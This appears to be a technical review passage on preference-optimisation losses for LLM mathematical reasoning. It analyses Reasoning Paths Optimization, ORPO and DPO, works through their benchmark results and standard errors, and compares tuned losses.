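ORPO compares whole solutions, so it lowers the probability of both sound and faulty steps in a rejected solution, much as DPO does. In October 2024, Chia and colleagues introduced Reasoning Paths Optimization, which instead applies the odds ratio to pairs of branches that start from each step of a correct solution. They also trained a model on the same branches with DPO's loss, so readers can separate the effect of branching from that of the odds ratio.

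### From one correct solution to many pairs

The method needs only problems with known answers. The model samples up to ten solutions to each problem and keeps the first correct one as the reference solution. If all ten are wrong, the problem is dropped. From the start of each step in the reference solution, the model then samples up to ten continuations, keeping the earlier steps fixed. It stops early once one continuation has reached the right answer and another a wrong one. These two continuations form a branch pair.

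At the third step of the tennis-ball problem, for example, the two branches share the first two correct lines, and then one might continue with 5 + 6 = 11 and the other with 5 + 6 = 13. At the second step, they share only the line about the 5 balls.

Write $b_i^+$ and $b_i^-$ for the right and wrong branches at step $i$, and $s_{<i}$ for the reference steps before it. With $n$ branch pairs, the loss is

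$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{reference}) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(b_i^+\mid x,s_{<i})}{\text{odds}(b_i^-\mid x,s_{<i})}\right)$$

The second term is ORPO's comparison, averaged over the branch pairs.

The limit of ten tries affects which steps supply pairs. If a fraction $q$ of the continuations from some point succeed, the chance that ten tries include both a success and a failure is $1-q^{10}-(1-q)^{10}$. In Beth's cookie problem, the model succeeded 88% of the time from the start and 90% of the time after "8 dozen". If it succeeded 99% of the time after "96 cookies", the chances of getting a pair at these three points would be 72%, 65% and 10%. Most pairs therefore come from points where the outcome is still uncertain, and nobody has to estimate success rates to find these points.

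### How tightly a branch pair brackets the error

Each branch runs to the final answer, so a wrong branch from step $i$ contains an error at step $i$ or later. Branch pairs therefore locate the error less precisely than Step-DPO, which isolates the faulty step, but more precisely than comparisons of whole solutions.

Applying the loss at every step puts more of the downward push on the faulty line, and we can estimate how much. Suppose each of the four lines in a tennis-ball solution has 10 tokens and the error in every wrong branch is in the third line, the addition. The wrong branches from the first three steps then have 40, 30 and 20 tokens, and the faulty line makes up 25%, 33% and 50% of them. The fourth step has no wrong branch because the sum is already correct by then. The odds-ratio loss divides by length, so if the three pairs are otherwise weighted equally, the faulty line gets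 36% of the downward push.

The faulty line's share would be 25% with a single pair of separately worded whole solutions, and 100% with Step-DPO. The two correct opening lines get 28% with branches, compared with 50% in the whole-solution pair. If we use DPO's loss on the same branches, the longer branches get more weight and the faulty line's share is 33%. About three-quarters of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the branching, and the rest from the odds-ratio loss.

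Branching also removes one of ORPO's side effects. When two complete solutions share an opening and the chosen one is longer, ORPO's comparison can lower the probability of the shared steps. In a branch pair, the shared steps are part of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't directly affect their probability. The SFT term raises it because those steps belong to the reference solution.

### The models and the baselines

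Chia and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, avoiding models already trained extensively in mathematics. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained each model on a single GPU, with three passes through the data.

They compared their method with four others. The one they call SFT trains the model to give only the final answer. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses supervised fine-tuning on a correct solution sampled from the model itself. DPO and ORPO each use one correct and one incorrect solution per problem.

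Their DPO baseline includes an SFT term on the chosen solution to make up for the lack of a separate SFT stage, so it resembles the combined loss of Pang and colleagues. That term added 11 points on GSM8K in Pang's experiment, so a comparison with plain DPO would probably have overstated the new method's advantage.

Chia and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.3$ by validation accuracy on MATH with Llama-3-8B and used it for every dataset. A very low value gave worse results because the model learned too little from the branches. High values didn't help either, which they attribute to the model losing its grounding in the reference solution.

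Even with a weight of 0.3, the comparison can push harder than the SFT term. The model generates the solutions at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, so their typical token probability $P$ tends to be high and the factor $1/(1-P)$ is large. If both branches have $P = 0.9$, the comparison pushes on each with an average strength of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, while the SFT term pushes on the reference with a strength of 1.

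### Does the gain come from branching or from the odds ratio?

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent. All four versions have an SFT term.

| What the loss compares | Loss | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | DPO | 58.5 | 19.6 | 47.7 |
| Whole solutions | Odds ratio (ORPO) | 61.7 | 21.3 | 50.4 |
| Branches | DPO | 60.7 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Branches | Odds ratio | 64.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 |

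On GSM8K, branching added 2.2 points with the DPO loss and 2.5 with the odds-ratio loss. Switching from the DPO loss to the odds-ratio loss added 3.2 points with whole solutions and 3.5 with branches. Each change helped about as much with the other as without it, so the benefit of branching doesn't seem to depend on the odds-ratio loss.

On MMLU-STEM, by contrast, the odds ratio raised accuracy by 2.7 points when the model trained on whole solutions but made no difference when it trained on branches. With or without it, the branch-trained model answered 198 of the 375 test questions correctly.

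Chia and colleagues set aside those 375 questions from 18 MMLU subjects. With so few questions, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the full method's 2.4-point lead over ORPO, or nine questions, could easily be due to chance. Its lead is 2.5 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 1.9, and 0.9 points on MATH, with a standard error of 0.8.

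Averaging gives more precise estimates, because each change appears twice in the table.

| Average change in accuracy | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches instead of whole solutions | +2.4 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Odds ratio instead of DPO | +3.4 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Standard error of either average | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Branching improves the score on all three tests, by between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors on each. No single result is conclusive, but chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain all three. The evidence for the odds ratio is somewhat stronger on GSM8K, but there is hardly any on MMLU-STEM. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the table has only one score for each setting.

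Results for other models are consistent with a small benefit. The next table shows the full method's lead over the best of the four baselines, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +3.1 | +0.8 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +2.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The largest gain, 4.3 points for Mistral, amounts to 16 questions and is only slightly more than one standard error. All nine differences are positive, which is more persuasive, especially since each is measured against whichever baseline did best. Chia and colleagues suggest that the gains on MATH are small because the models often can't find a correct solution to start from. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

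### More pairs, and labels from answers only

The main weakness of the experiment is that branching also provides more training data. On GSM8K, the DPO and ORPO baselines for Llama-3-8B had 5,667 pairs, one per problem. Reasoning Paths Optimization had 5,752 reference solutions, each of which could supply several branch pairs. The human-written solutions to the GSM8K training problems average 4.57 steps (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024, *PORT*). If the model's solutions were about as long and every step yielded a pair, branching would produce about 26,000 pairs, more than four times the baselines' number.

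More pairs can help even when they compare whole solutions. Pang and colleagues gained 1.7 points on GSM8K by doubling the number of such pairs, which is a large part of the 2.5-point gain discussed here. A fairer baseline would give ORPO as many whole-solution pairs per problem as the new method has branch pairs. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on where the branches start.

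One ablation varied the reference solutions. Llama-3-8B scored 64.2% on GSM8K with the first correct solution as the reference, 63.5% with a correct solution picked at random from ten samples, and 65.2% with three random correct solutions. The model samples its solutions independently, so the first correct one is no different on average from a random correct one. The 0.7-point gap between those two settings is therefore noise, and it shows roughly how much the score varies between repeats of the procedure. Going from one random reference to three added 1.7 points, which is again consistent with a benefit from more data.

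The branch labels also depend entirely on final answers, so a branch labelled right may contain a wrong step. The reference solution may contain one too, and the SFT term then reinforces it. This is a much bigger problem for MMLU-STEM than for GSM8K. A model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right letter at least once in ten tries, so it would nearly always find a "correct" reference solution. Guesses rarely succeed on GSM8K because the answer can be any number.

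### Do the solutions themselves improve?

Chia and colleagues looked for signs that their method improves the reasoning as well as the answers. They grouped MATH problems by the number of reasoning steps and compared Llama-3-8B's results under their method with its results under ORPO. The benefit appeared on the longer solutions. Better credit assignment would produce this pattern, because a whole-response loss acts on more sound steps when the solution is long. But a longer reference solution also supplies more branch pairs, so the extra data could explain the result too.

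They also measured how well the numbers in a generated GSM8K solution match those in the human-written one. The F1 score was 80.9 for their method, 79.5 for ORPO, 79.0 for DPO and 77.5 for RFT. Part of the 1.4-point lead over ORPO comes from higher accuracy, since solutions with the right answer tend to contain the right intermediate numbers. If correct solutions average 90 on this measure and incorrect ones about 63, a 2.5-percentage-point increase in accuracy would raise the score by about 0.7, even with both averages unchanged. The measure also doesn't account for what each number is used for, so it can't show whether a model has stopped making a particular kind of mistake.

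In the paper's example problem, John solves the first side of a Rubik's cube in 5 minutes, the second and third in twice that time each, and the last two in half the time of the first. The right answer is 5 + 10 + 10 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 30 minutes. The ORPO model wrote a single line of arithmetic that doubled the time for every side after the first, and got 55. The DPO model also wrote a single line and got 35. The model trained on branches described the sides in separate sentences and got 30.

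If this example is typical, some of the gain may come from a change in style. A model that writes out more steps has more chances to get each one right, whether or not training has taught it which steps tend to fail. Comparing the methods on solutions of similar length and layout would be one way to check this, but Chia and colleagues don't report doing so.

In another test, the model wrote Python programs instead of sentences, and a computer ran them. This prevents arithmetic slips such as 5 + 6 = 13, so the remaining errors are in how the model sets up the calculation. ORPO scored 61.6% on GSM8K, and Reasoning Paths Optimization scored 63.4%. The 1.8-point lead is about one standard error, so it is only weak evidence that branching also helps with setup errors.

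### Tests where other methods win

Outside mathematics and science, training on answers alone often beat every method that used reasoning. The table below gives scores for Llama-3-8B, then for its Instruct version. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande | All of MMLU |
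|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 82.7 / 82.3 | 86.0 / 84.8 | 63.7 / 63.4 |
| DPO | 72.7 / 70.4 | 57.9 / 63.7 | 56.5 / 67.9 |
| ORPO | 76.8 / 74.0 | 67.0 / 67.7 | 59.7 / 63.9 |
| Branches, odds ratio | 79.7 / 77.7 | 73.6 / 71.2 | 62.0 / 65.6 |

Chia and colleagues say bare answers do well because most of these questions take only one or two steps. They add that their method still does better than other preference methods when the model reasons step by step. The Instruct model is an exception on MMLU, where it scores 67.9% with DPO and 65.6% with the branches. If they used all 14,042 test questions, that gap is about four standard errors. DPO's score rose by more than 11 points from the base model to the Instruct model, while the other scores in that column changed by less than 5. The ranking of the losses evidently depends on the starting model.

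The Winogrande scores also make it less clear why branching works. For the base model, branching beat ORPO by 6.6 points on this test, more than on any of the mathematics or science tests. Yet Winogrande questions have only two options, so worthless reasoning reaches the right answer half the time and the branch labels give very little information about individual steps. If branching helped mainly by locating faulty steps, the largest gain should be on long problems with reliable labels. Something else, such as the larger number of pairs, probably contributes.

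### Branching with an odds ratio in later work

No one outside the original team seems to have repeated this experiment. The closest later test is by Yu and colleagues, whose method, GPO, branches at one estimated critical step. They tried it with ORPO as well as DPO, on the same 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each sampled solution contributes one critical step and one pair, so the branch version has less of an advantage in the amount of data.

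| Test | ORPO, whole solutions | ORPO, branches | Gain with ORPO | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 88.2 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| MMLU (all subjects) | 57.7 | 58.7 | +1.0 | +1.9 |

Branching improved scores with both losses on every test, which supports the main idea of Reasoning Paths Optimization. With branches, however, ORPO lost its advantage over DPO, which scored higher on all three tests and led by 8.6 points on MATH-500, more than three standard errors.

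ORPO may be at a disadvantage on long reasoning traces because averaging over length reduces the effect of a single decisive token. Its settings could also be the cause, since Yu and colleagues list a learning rate for ORPO but no value of $\lambda$.

The paper describes its scores as averages of three runs. But all ten MATH-500 scores it gives for trained models correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 500, and each average of three runs would have only about a one-in-three chance of doing so. The scores may therefore come from single runs, so the small gains on GSM8K and MMLU deserve some caution.

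Lahlou and colleagues applied the odds ratio to single steps. Their chosen response is the next line of a human-written GSM8K solution. The rejected response is the same line with its digits replaced at random, so that "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". The pair isolates the wrong numbers, and nobody has to judge steps or sample continuations. However, a model would seldom make errors this odd on its own.

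They started with an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model that scored 55.4% on GSM8K after SFT. DPO on the digit pairs raised this to 58.9%, while ORPO left it at 55.4%. The ORPO result is weak evidence against using the odds ratio on single steps, because the score stayed the same only because the model had hardly trained. The best ORPO setting they found was $\lambda = 0.001$ with a learning rate of $10^{-8}$. That learning rate is 800 times smaller than the one they used for DPO, and such a small $\lambda$ practically removes the comparison from the loss.

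None of the settings that would have changed the model more did better than this one, possibly because ORPO's SFT term repeats lines the model had already seen three times during SFT. Lahlou and colleagues found signs of overfitting at that stage, with accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, falling from 33.5% after one pass through the data to 30.7% after three. They also tried only three learning rates for ORPO, two of them tiny. They searched more thoroughly for DPO's settings but judged them by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, so DPO's score is probably somewhat too high.

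The same team tested whether a pair should stop after one step. When they added the rest of the human-written solution to both responses, DPO's score fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. This slightly favours isolating the step, but the gap is less than one standard error. The added text was also correct in both responses, whereas a wrong branch in Reasoning Paths Optimization continues from its own mistake.

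Outside mathematics, *COS(M+O)S* (2025) comes closest to applying the odds-ratio loss at every step. It trains a model to write stories by building a search tree of possible plot developments and applying ORPO to pairs of actions at the same node. Here the SFT term also helps to assign credit, because an action that beats many alternatives is the chosen response in many pairs, and each pair raises its probability. Reasoning Paths Optimization lacks this effect, since its SFT term covers only the reference solution. The story model ranked the higher-value action above the alternative in 98% of held-out pairs, though, as with other preference models, good ranking doesn't guarantee good writing.

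Other work has applied odds-ratio losses to whole solutions. *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which trains a smaller student model, compares complete right and wrong reasoning traces and sets $\lambda$ to 1 to discourage the wrong ones more strongly. In chat training, Hong and colleagues saw both chosen and rejected responses become less likely at this value. Most step-level methods use other losses. The examples in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* include Step-KTO, which adapts a loss that uses individually labelled responses, and Hard Negative DPO, which gives more weight to nearly correct solutions.

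Branching at every step also becomes impractical for long reasoning traces. With up to ten tries per step, a trace of 190 lines could need 1,900 continuations for one problem. For traces of about this length, Yu and colleagues treated every 15 lines as one step. GPO with the DPO loss then scored 36.0% on 200 difficult questions, compared with 29.0% for ordinary DPO.

Reinforcement learning methods also have to choose where to branch. *GraphPO* (2026) found that reasoning paths tend to be similar at first and diverge later. The method did better with 4, 5, 3 and 2 branches at successive stages than with 4 at each, which *GraphPO* attributes to the extra branching in the middle, where the paths begin to diverge. It also found that too many branches can hurt, because a fixed token budget then leaves fewer tokens for each path.

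## Do odds-ratio losses beat DPO when both are tuned?

The odds-ratio loss beat DPO on GSM8K in the Reasoning Paths Optimization experiments, but DPO was well ahead on MATH-500 in experiments by Yu and colleagues. Such results are hard to interpret because the losses often went through different training stages or were tried with only a few settings each. Gorbatovski and colleagues (posted February 2025, published at ICML 2026) ran a more even comparison, starting every loss from the same model and searching for the best settings for each. ORPO and DPO performed about equally well in both chat and mathematics.

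### Giving every loss the same treatment

DPO normally starts from a model that has been through SFT, whereas ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues put every model through a separate SFT stage first. They then trained ORPO without its SFT term, leaving only the comparison, and added a scaling factor $\beta$ to the log odds:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\text{odds}(y_w)-\beta\log\text{odds}(y_l)\Big)$$

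Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the original comparison. As in DPO, a smaller $\beta$ makes the updates weaken later. For a pair with $P_w = 0.8$ and $P_l = 0.6$, the sigmoid factor is 0.27 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 when $\beta = 0.2$.

ORPO's existing weight $\lambda$ can't serve this purpose, because it only multiplies the comparison term by a constant. Without an SFT term to balance against, that constant has little effect, because the team used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its size.

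The first test used Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback chat data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of up to about 0.9 points.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's comparison alone | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

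The separate SFT stage helped only after the SFT term was removed from the second stage. For one-stage ORPO, the best $\lambda$ was 1, the largest value tried, so a larger weight on the odds-ratio term might have narrowed the gap.

In a second set of runs, which began with SFT on a larger chat dataset, tuning $\beta$ added a further 3.5 points to ORPO's win rate. ORPO's best result was then 28.3%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

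In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) also found that an SFT term hurt performance in chat. Adding one to a length-normalised version of DPO lowered the win rate from 44.3% to 39.9%. Pang and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where an SFT term raised DPO's accuracy by 11 points. One possible reason is that a chosen GSM8K solution has at least reached the right answer, whereas a chosen chat reply is only the better of two, so imitating it closely may hold back a model that can already write better ones.

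### The mathematics results

For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on the mathematical reasoning part of UltraInteract, with 78,080 worked solutions for SFT and 52,864 preference pairs. They tried four learning rates with each value of $\beta$, which made 24 settings for DPO and 52 for ORPO. The wider search gives ORPO a slight advantage, since the best of 52 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 24.

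The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best setting for each loss. Pairwise losses depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses, such as ASFT, score each response separately. IPO resembles DPO but pushes the gap towards a fixed value. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise losses that use DPO's ratio to a reference model.

| Loss after SFT | Type | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 14B | MATH-500, 7B | MATH-500, 14B |
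|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.8 | 71.6 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 83.0 | 87.3 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 82.4 | 86.6 | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 78.9 | 85.9 | 48.4 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 83.0 | 86.9 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 80.7 | 87.2 | 45.9 | 50.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 79.1 | 86.9 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 82.7 | 87.6 | 46.9 | 51.2 |
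| ASFT | Pointwise | 81.3 | 83.9 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

ORPO and DPO are within half a point of each other in three of the four columns. DPO leads by 1.3 points in the fourth, which is MATH-500 with the smaller model, but a score on 500 problems can have a standard error of about 2 points. Across six mathematics tests, the 14-billion-parameter models averaged 32.8% with either loss.

The scores are averages over eight sampled answers per problem and four random seeds. The untrained models' scores also vary across seeds, so the seeds must change how answers are sampled, not how the models are trained. As in most of this literature, we don't know how much a second training run would change the ranking.

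All eight losses raised accuracy above the SFT model's, by 12 to 16 points on GSM8K and 9 to 15 on MATH-500, without an SFT term during preference training. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, DPO after SFT lowered GSM8K accuracy by almost 5 points. Plain DPO on whole solutions can evidently work well with suitable data and settings. But part of the gain may be recovery of abilities that SFT had damaged. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.9% before any training, 0.8% after SFT and 1.1% after DPO.

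### Does it matter whether a loss compares the two responses?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters more than whether it uses an odds ratio or a reference ratio. Their MATH-500 results support this, since every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one with both models, by an average of 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.8 at 14 billion. If the type of loss made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 70 times for each model. On GSM8K there is no such split, and Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, scored highest with the larger model.

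Cleaner comparisons keep the score the same and change only the type of loss. On MATH-500 with the larger model, the pairwise loss beat the pointwise loss by 3.8 points with log odds (ORPO against ASFT), by 2.5 with the score from AlphaPO, another reference-free method, and by 0.6 with a score based on the forward KL divergence. But the pairwise loss with the forward-KL score reached only 47.2%, below all four pointwise losses in the table. The choice of score is therefore secondary to the type of loss only among scores that work reasonably well.

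Their explanation is based on the average score of the responses to a prompt, which they call prompt-specific bias. Some problems lead to predictable text whether the solution is right or wrong, so both responses have high odds. Suppose $P_w = 0.9$ and $P_l = 0.8$. The derivatives of ASFT's alignment loss with respect to the two log odds are −0.1 and +0.8, which add up to +0.7, so the loss falls if both scores fall by the same small amount. For a harder problem with $P_w = 0.3$ and $P_l = 0.2$, the sum is −0.5, so the loss falls if both scores rise by the same small amount.

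Neither shift changes which response the policy prefers. A pairwise loss doesn't reward such shifts, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap unchanged. In the first example, ORPO's derivatives are −0.31 and +0.31, which sum to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity on these shifts, leaving less for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

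They tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging results over 1,000 runs. Without an artificial bias, both types of loss ranked the responses equally well. When they added a bias by raising both scores for half of the prompts, the pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, but the difference disappeared above four. They infer that the type of loss matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. That fits their chat results, but they had no independent measure of difficulty to predict where the difference would appear.

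### A complication at small values of β

The settings that worked best in mathematics make this explanation less convincing. ORPO's best $\beta$ was 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one, far below the original value of 1. When $z$ is close to zero, $-\log\sigma(z)$ is approximately $\log 2 - z/2$. Writing $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the two log odds, we get

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big) \approx \log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}s_w+\frac{\beta}{2}s_l$$

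Even if the log odds differ by 5, the sigmoid factor at $\beta = 0.005$ is still 0.494, so the updates hardly weaken during training and each response has a separate term. The best version of ORPO is therefore, in effect, no longer pairwise.

ASFT reduces to the same formula, apart from a constant, when its $\beta$ is small. The search for ASFT included $\beta = 0.01$, where its coefficients differ from ORPO's by only a few per cent. ASFT should therefore have been able to nearly match ORPO's 55.0% on MATH-500, but its selected setting, $\beta = 0.5$, scored 51.2%. Variation between training runs or optimiser details may explain part of that gap.

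With the larger model, the other three pointwise losses also worked best at very small values of $\beta$, between 0.00001 and 0.0005. At these values they all reduce to nearly the same linear loss on the reference ratios, up to a constant factor that Adam largely removes. Accordingly, their scores are within 0.9 points of each other on MATH-500 and 0.7 on GSM8K. The linear loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal weight, so it puts almost no pressure on them to move in the same direction.

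DPO and IPO used settings at which the updates weaken as the gap widens. Among the losses with a reference model, the pairwise ones may therefore have done better on MATH-500 because their updates shrank before training went too far. A larger $\beta$ can also weaken the updates of a pointwise loss, but the loss then pushes on the overall level of the scores again. This would explain why tiny values of $\beta$ did best in the search, but not why ORPO did so well without its updates weakening.

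All the pairs in these experiments consist of whole responses, so the results don't bear directly on credit for single steps. They can help someone choose a loss for a given set of pairs, but not decide whether to build step pairs.

### Comparisons with narrower searches

Results from other comparisons differ on which loss is better, and the learning rate may be one reason. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' two-stage experiments, ORPO did best at rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested several losses on GSM8K and MATH, using training data from several sources. On data from a tree search, ORPO did best at $5\times10^{-7}$, reaching 79.0% on GSM8K and 50.8% on MATH, the highest scores of any loss on those data. The rate recommended for the original ORPO, $8\times10^{-6}$, was 16 times as high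 and substantially reduced accuracy. On data from another source, SimPO consistently beat the other losses.

In Lahlou and colleagues' study with corrupted digits, DPO improved on SFT but ORPO didn't. They describe their tuning as extensive, but they tried no ORPO learning rates between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, where the other studies found their best rates. They also used LoRA, which often needs higher rates, so the best rate for their model could lie outside that gap.

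Yu and colleagues used LoRA too, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for ORPO and $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO on all seven of their benchmarks. With whole solutions, DPO led by 7 points on MATH-500, but ORPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K. Since they kept the settings fixed, the large gap on MATH-500 may reflect those settings more than the losses.

A study of science tutoring favours ORPO. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, to explain school science questions. They used about 6,220 questions with pictures from the ScienceQA dataset. For each question, two other models each wrote an explanation, and GPT-4o chose the better one. All the losses used default hyperparameters. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' explanations from 1 to 5.

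| Training | Average rating, all data | Average rating, half the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | – |
| SFT | 3.19 | 3.04 |
| DPO | 3.08 | 3.03 |
| SimPO | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| ORPO | 3.35 | 3.16 |

With about 2,020 test questions, ORPO's lead of 0.27 over DPO is too large to be due to the choice of questions. But ORPO's SFT term trained the model to imitate the better explanations, and SFT alone beat DPO, so the odds ratio may have contributed only the remaining 0.16. The ratings also measure clarity and encouragement more than scientific accuracy. For example, CogVLM2, one of the two models that wrote the training explanations, answered 97% of the questions correctly but received an average tutoring rating of 2.30.

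*ORPO-Distill* gives a better idea of what ORPO adds to SFT, but it has no DPO baseline. Its students, with 1.1 and 1.8 billion parameters, learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher's correct solutions. SFT on eight varied solutions per problem gave GSM8K scores of 36.2% and 47.5%. Adding the students' own wrong solutions through ORPO raised these to 39.5% and 51.3%, and refreshing half of the wrong solutions during training raised them to 40.7% and 52.5%. The team didn't tune the weight $\lambda$.

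The source of the rejected solutions made a larger difference there. With the same loss, the larger student scored 45.9% on ARC-Challenge when the wrong solutions came from the teacher and 56.5% when they came from the student itself. This 10.6-point gap is larger than any between tuned ORPO and DPO.

Zhao and colleagues report one of DPO's clearest wins in chat. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass on pairs of its own replies. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.9% before training, 38.0% after DPO and still 22.9% after ORPO. The researchers searched extensively for good settings for DPO and its components. ORPO left the win rate unchanged, which, like its result in the digit experiment, suggests that its settings were unsuitable.

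### When is it worth dropping the reference model?

If tuned ORPO and DPO perform equally well, the choice depends on time, memory and reliability. ORPO saves a modest amount of time and memory by dropping the reference model, but DPO can get most of the same savings by storing and reusing the reference log-probabilities. With LoRA, DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model, because the original weights stay frozen and switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model. Dropping the reference model therefore helps most when someone updates all the weights of a large model, on hardware with little memory to spare, and trains on each set of pairs only once.

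ORPO is also attractive because it can train a base model in one stage. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat test, however, one-stage training scored about 9 points lower than two-stage training. The extra stage doesn't need much data, since models trained on 5 to 10% of the SFT dataset, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, reached at least 95% of the scores they got with all of it. One-stage training makes more sense for distillation, where the main aim is to imitate a stronger model's solutions and the rejected solutions are a useful addition.

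With even less SFT data, a reference model seems to help. When the SFT stage used 1–5% of the dataset, DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free losses.

The two-stage version of ORPO has neither a reference model nor an SFT term to keep the policy near its starting point. In the mathematics runs, the tiny $\beta$ also meant that the updates never weakened on their own. The short training limited the drift. At the batch size of 128 that the team used for chat, one pass through 52,864 pairs takes 413 updates. With a learning rate that falls steadily from $3\times10^{-7}$ to zero, Adam can move each weight by only about 0.00006 in total, even if every update points the same way. Longer training or a higher learning rate would remove this protection.

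ORPO also seems more sensitive to its settings. In the chat runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, its best setting beat DPO's best by 1.4 points, but its second- and third-best settings averaged 24.4%, compared with 25.8% for DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise observe that losses with a reference model are generally more stable, although those losses' best results are no better. For someone who can do only a few training runs, this stability is a better reason to choose DPO than any difference in peak accuracy.

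As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues keep part of the reference model's influence by multiplying the length-normalised reference term by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and replacing the rest with SimPO's constant target margin. This raised the win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%, and a change to the learning-rate schedule brought it to 48.5%. But SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 48.4% with tuned settings, so the partial reference brought no clear benefit for the extra computation.

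A reference model also does not guarantee that the policy keeps its other abilities. DPO uses one, yet training with it on chat preferences caused a large drop in the model's GSM8K score.
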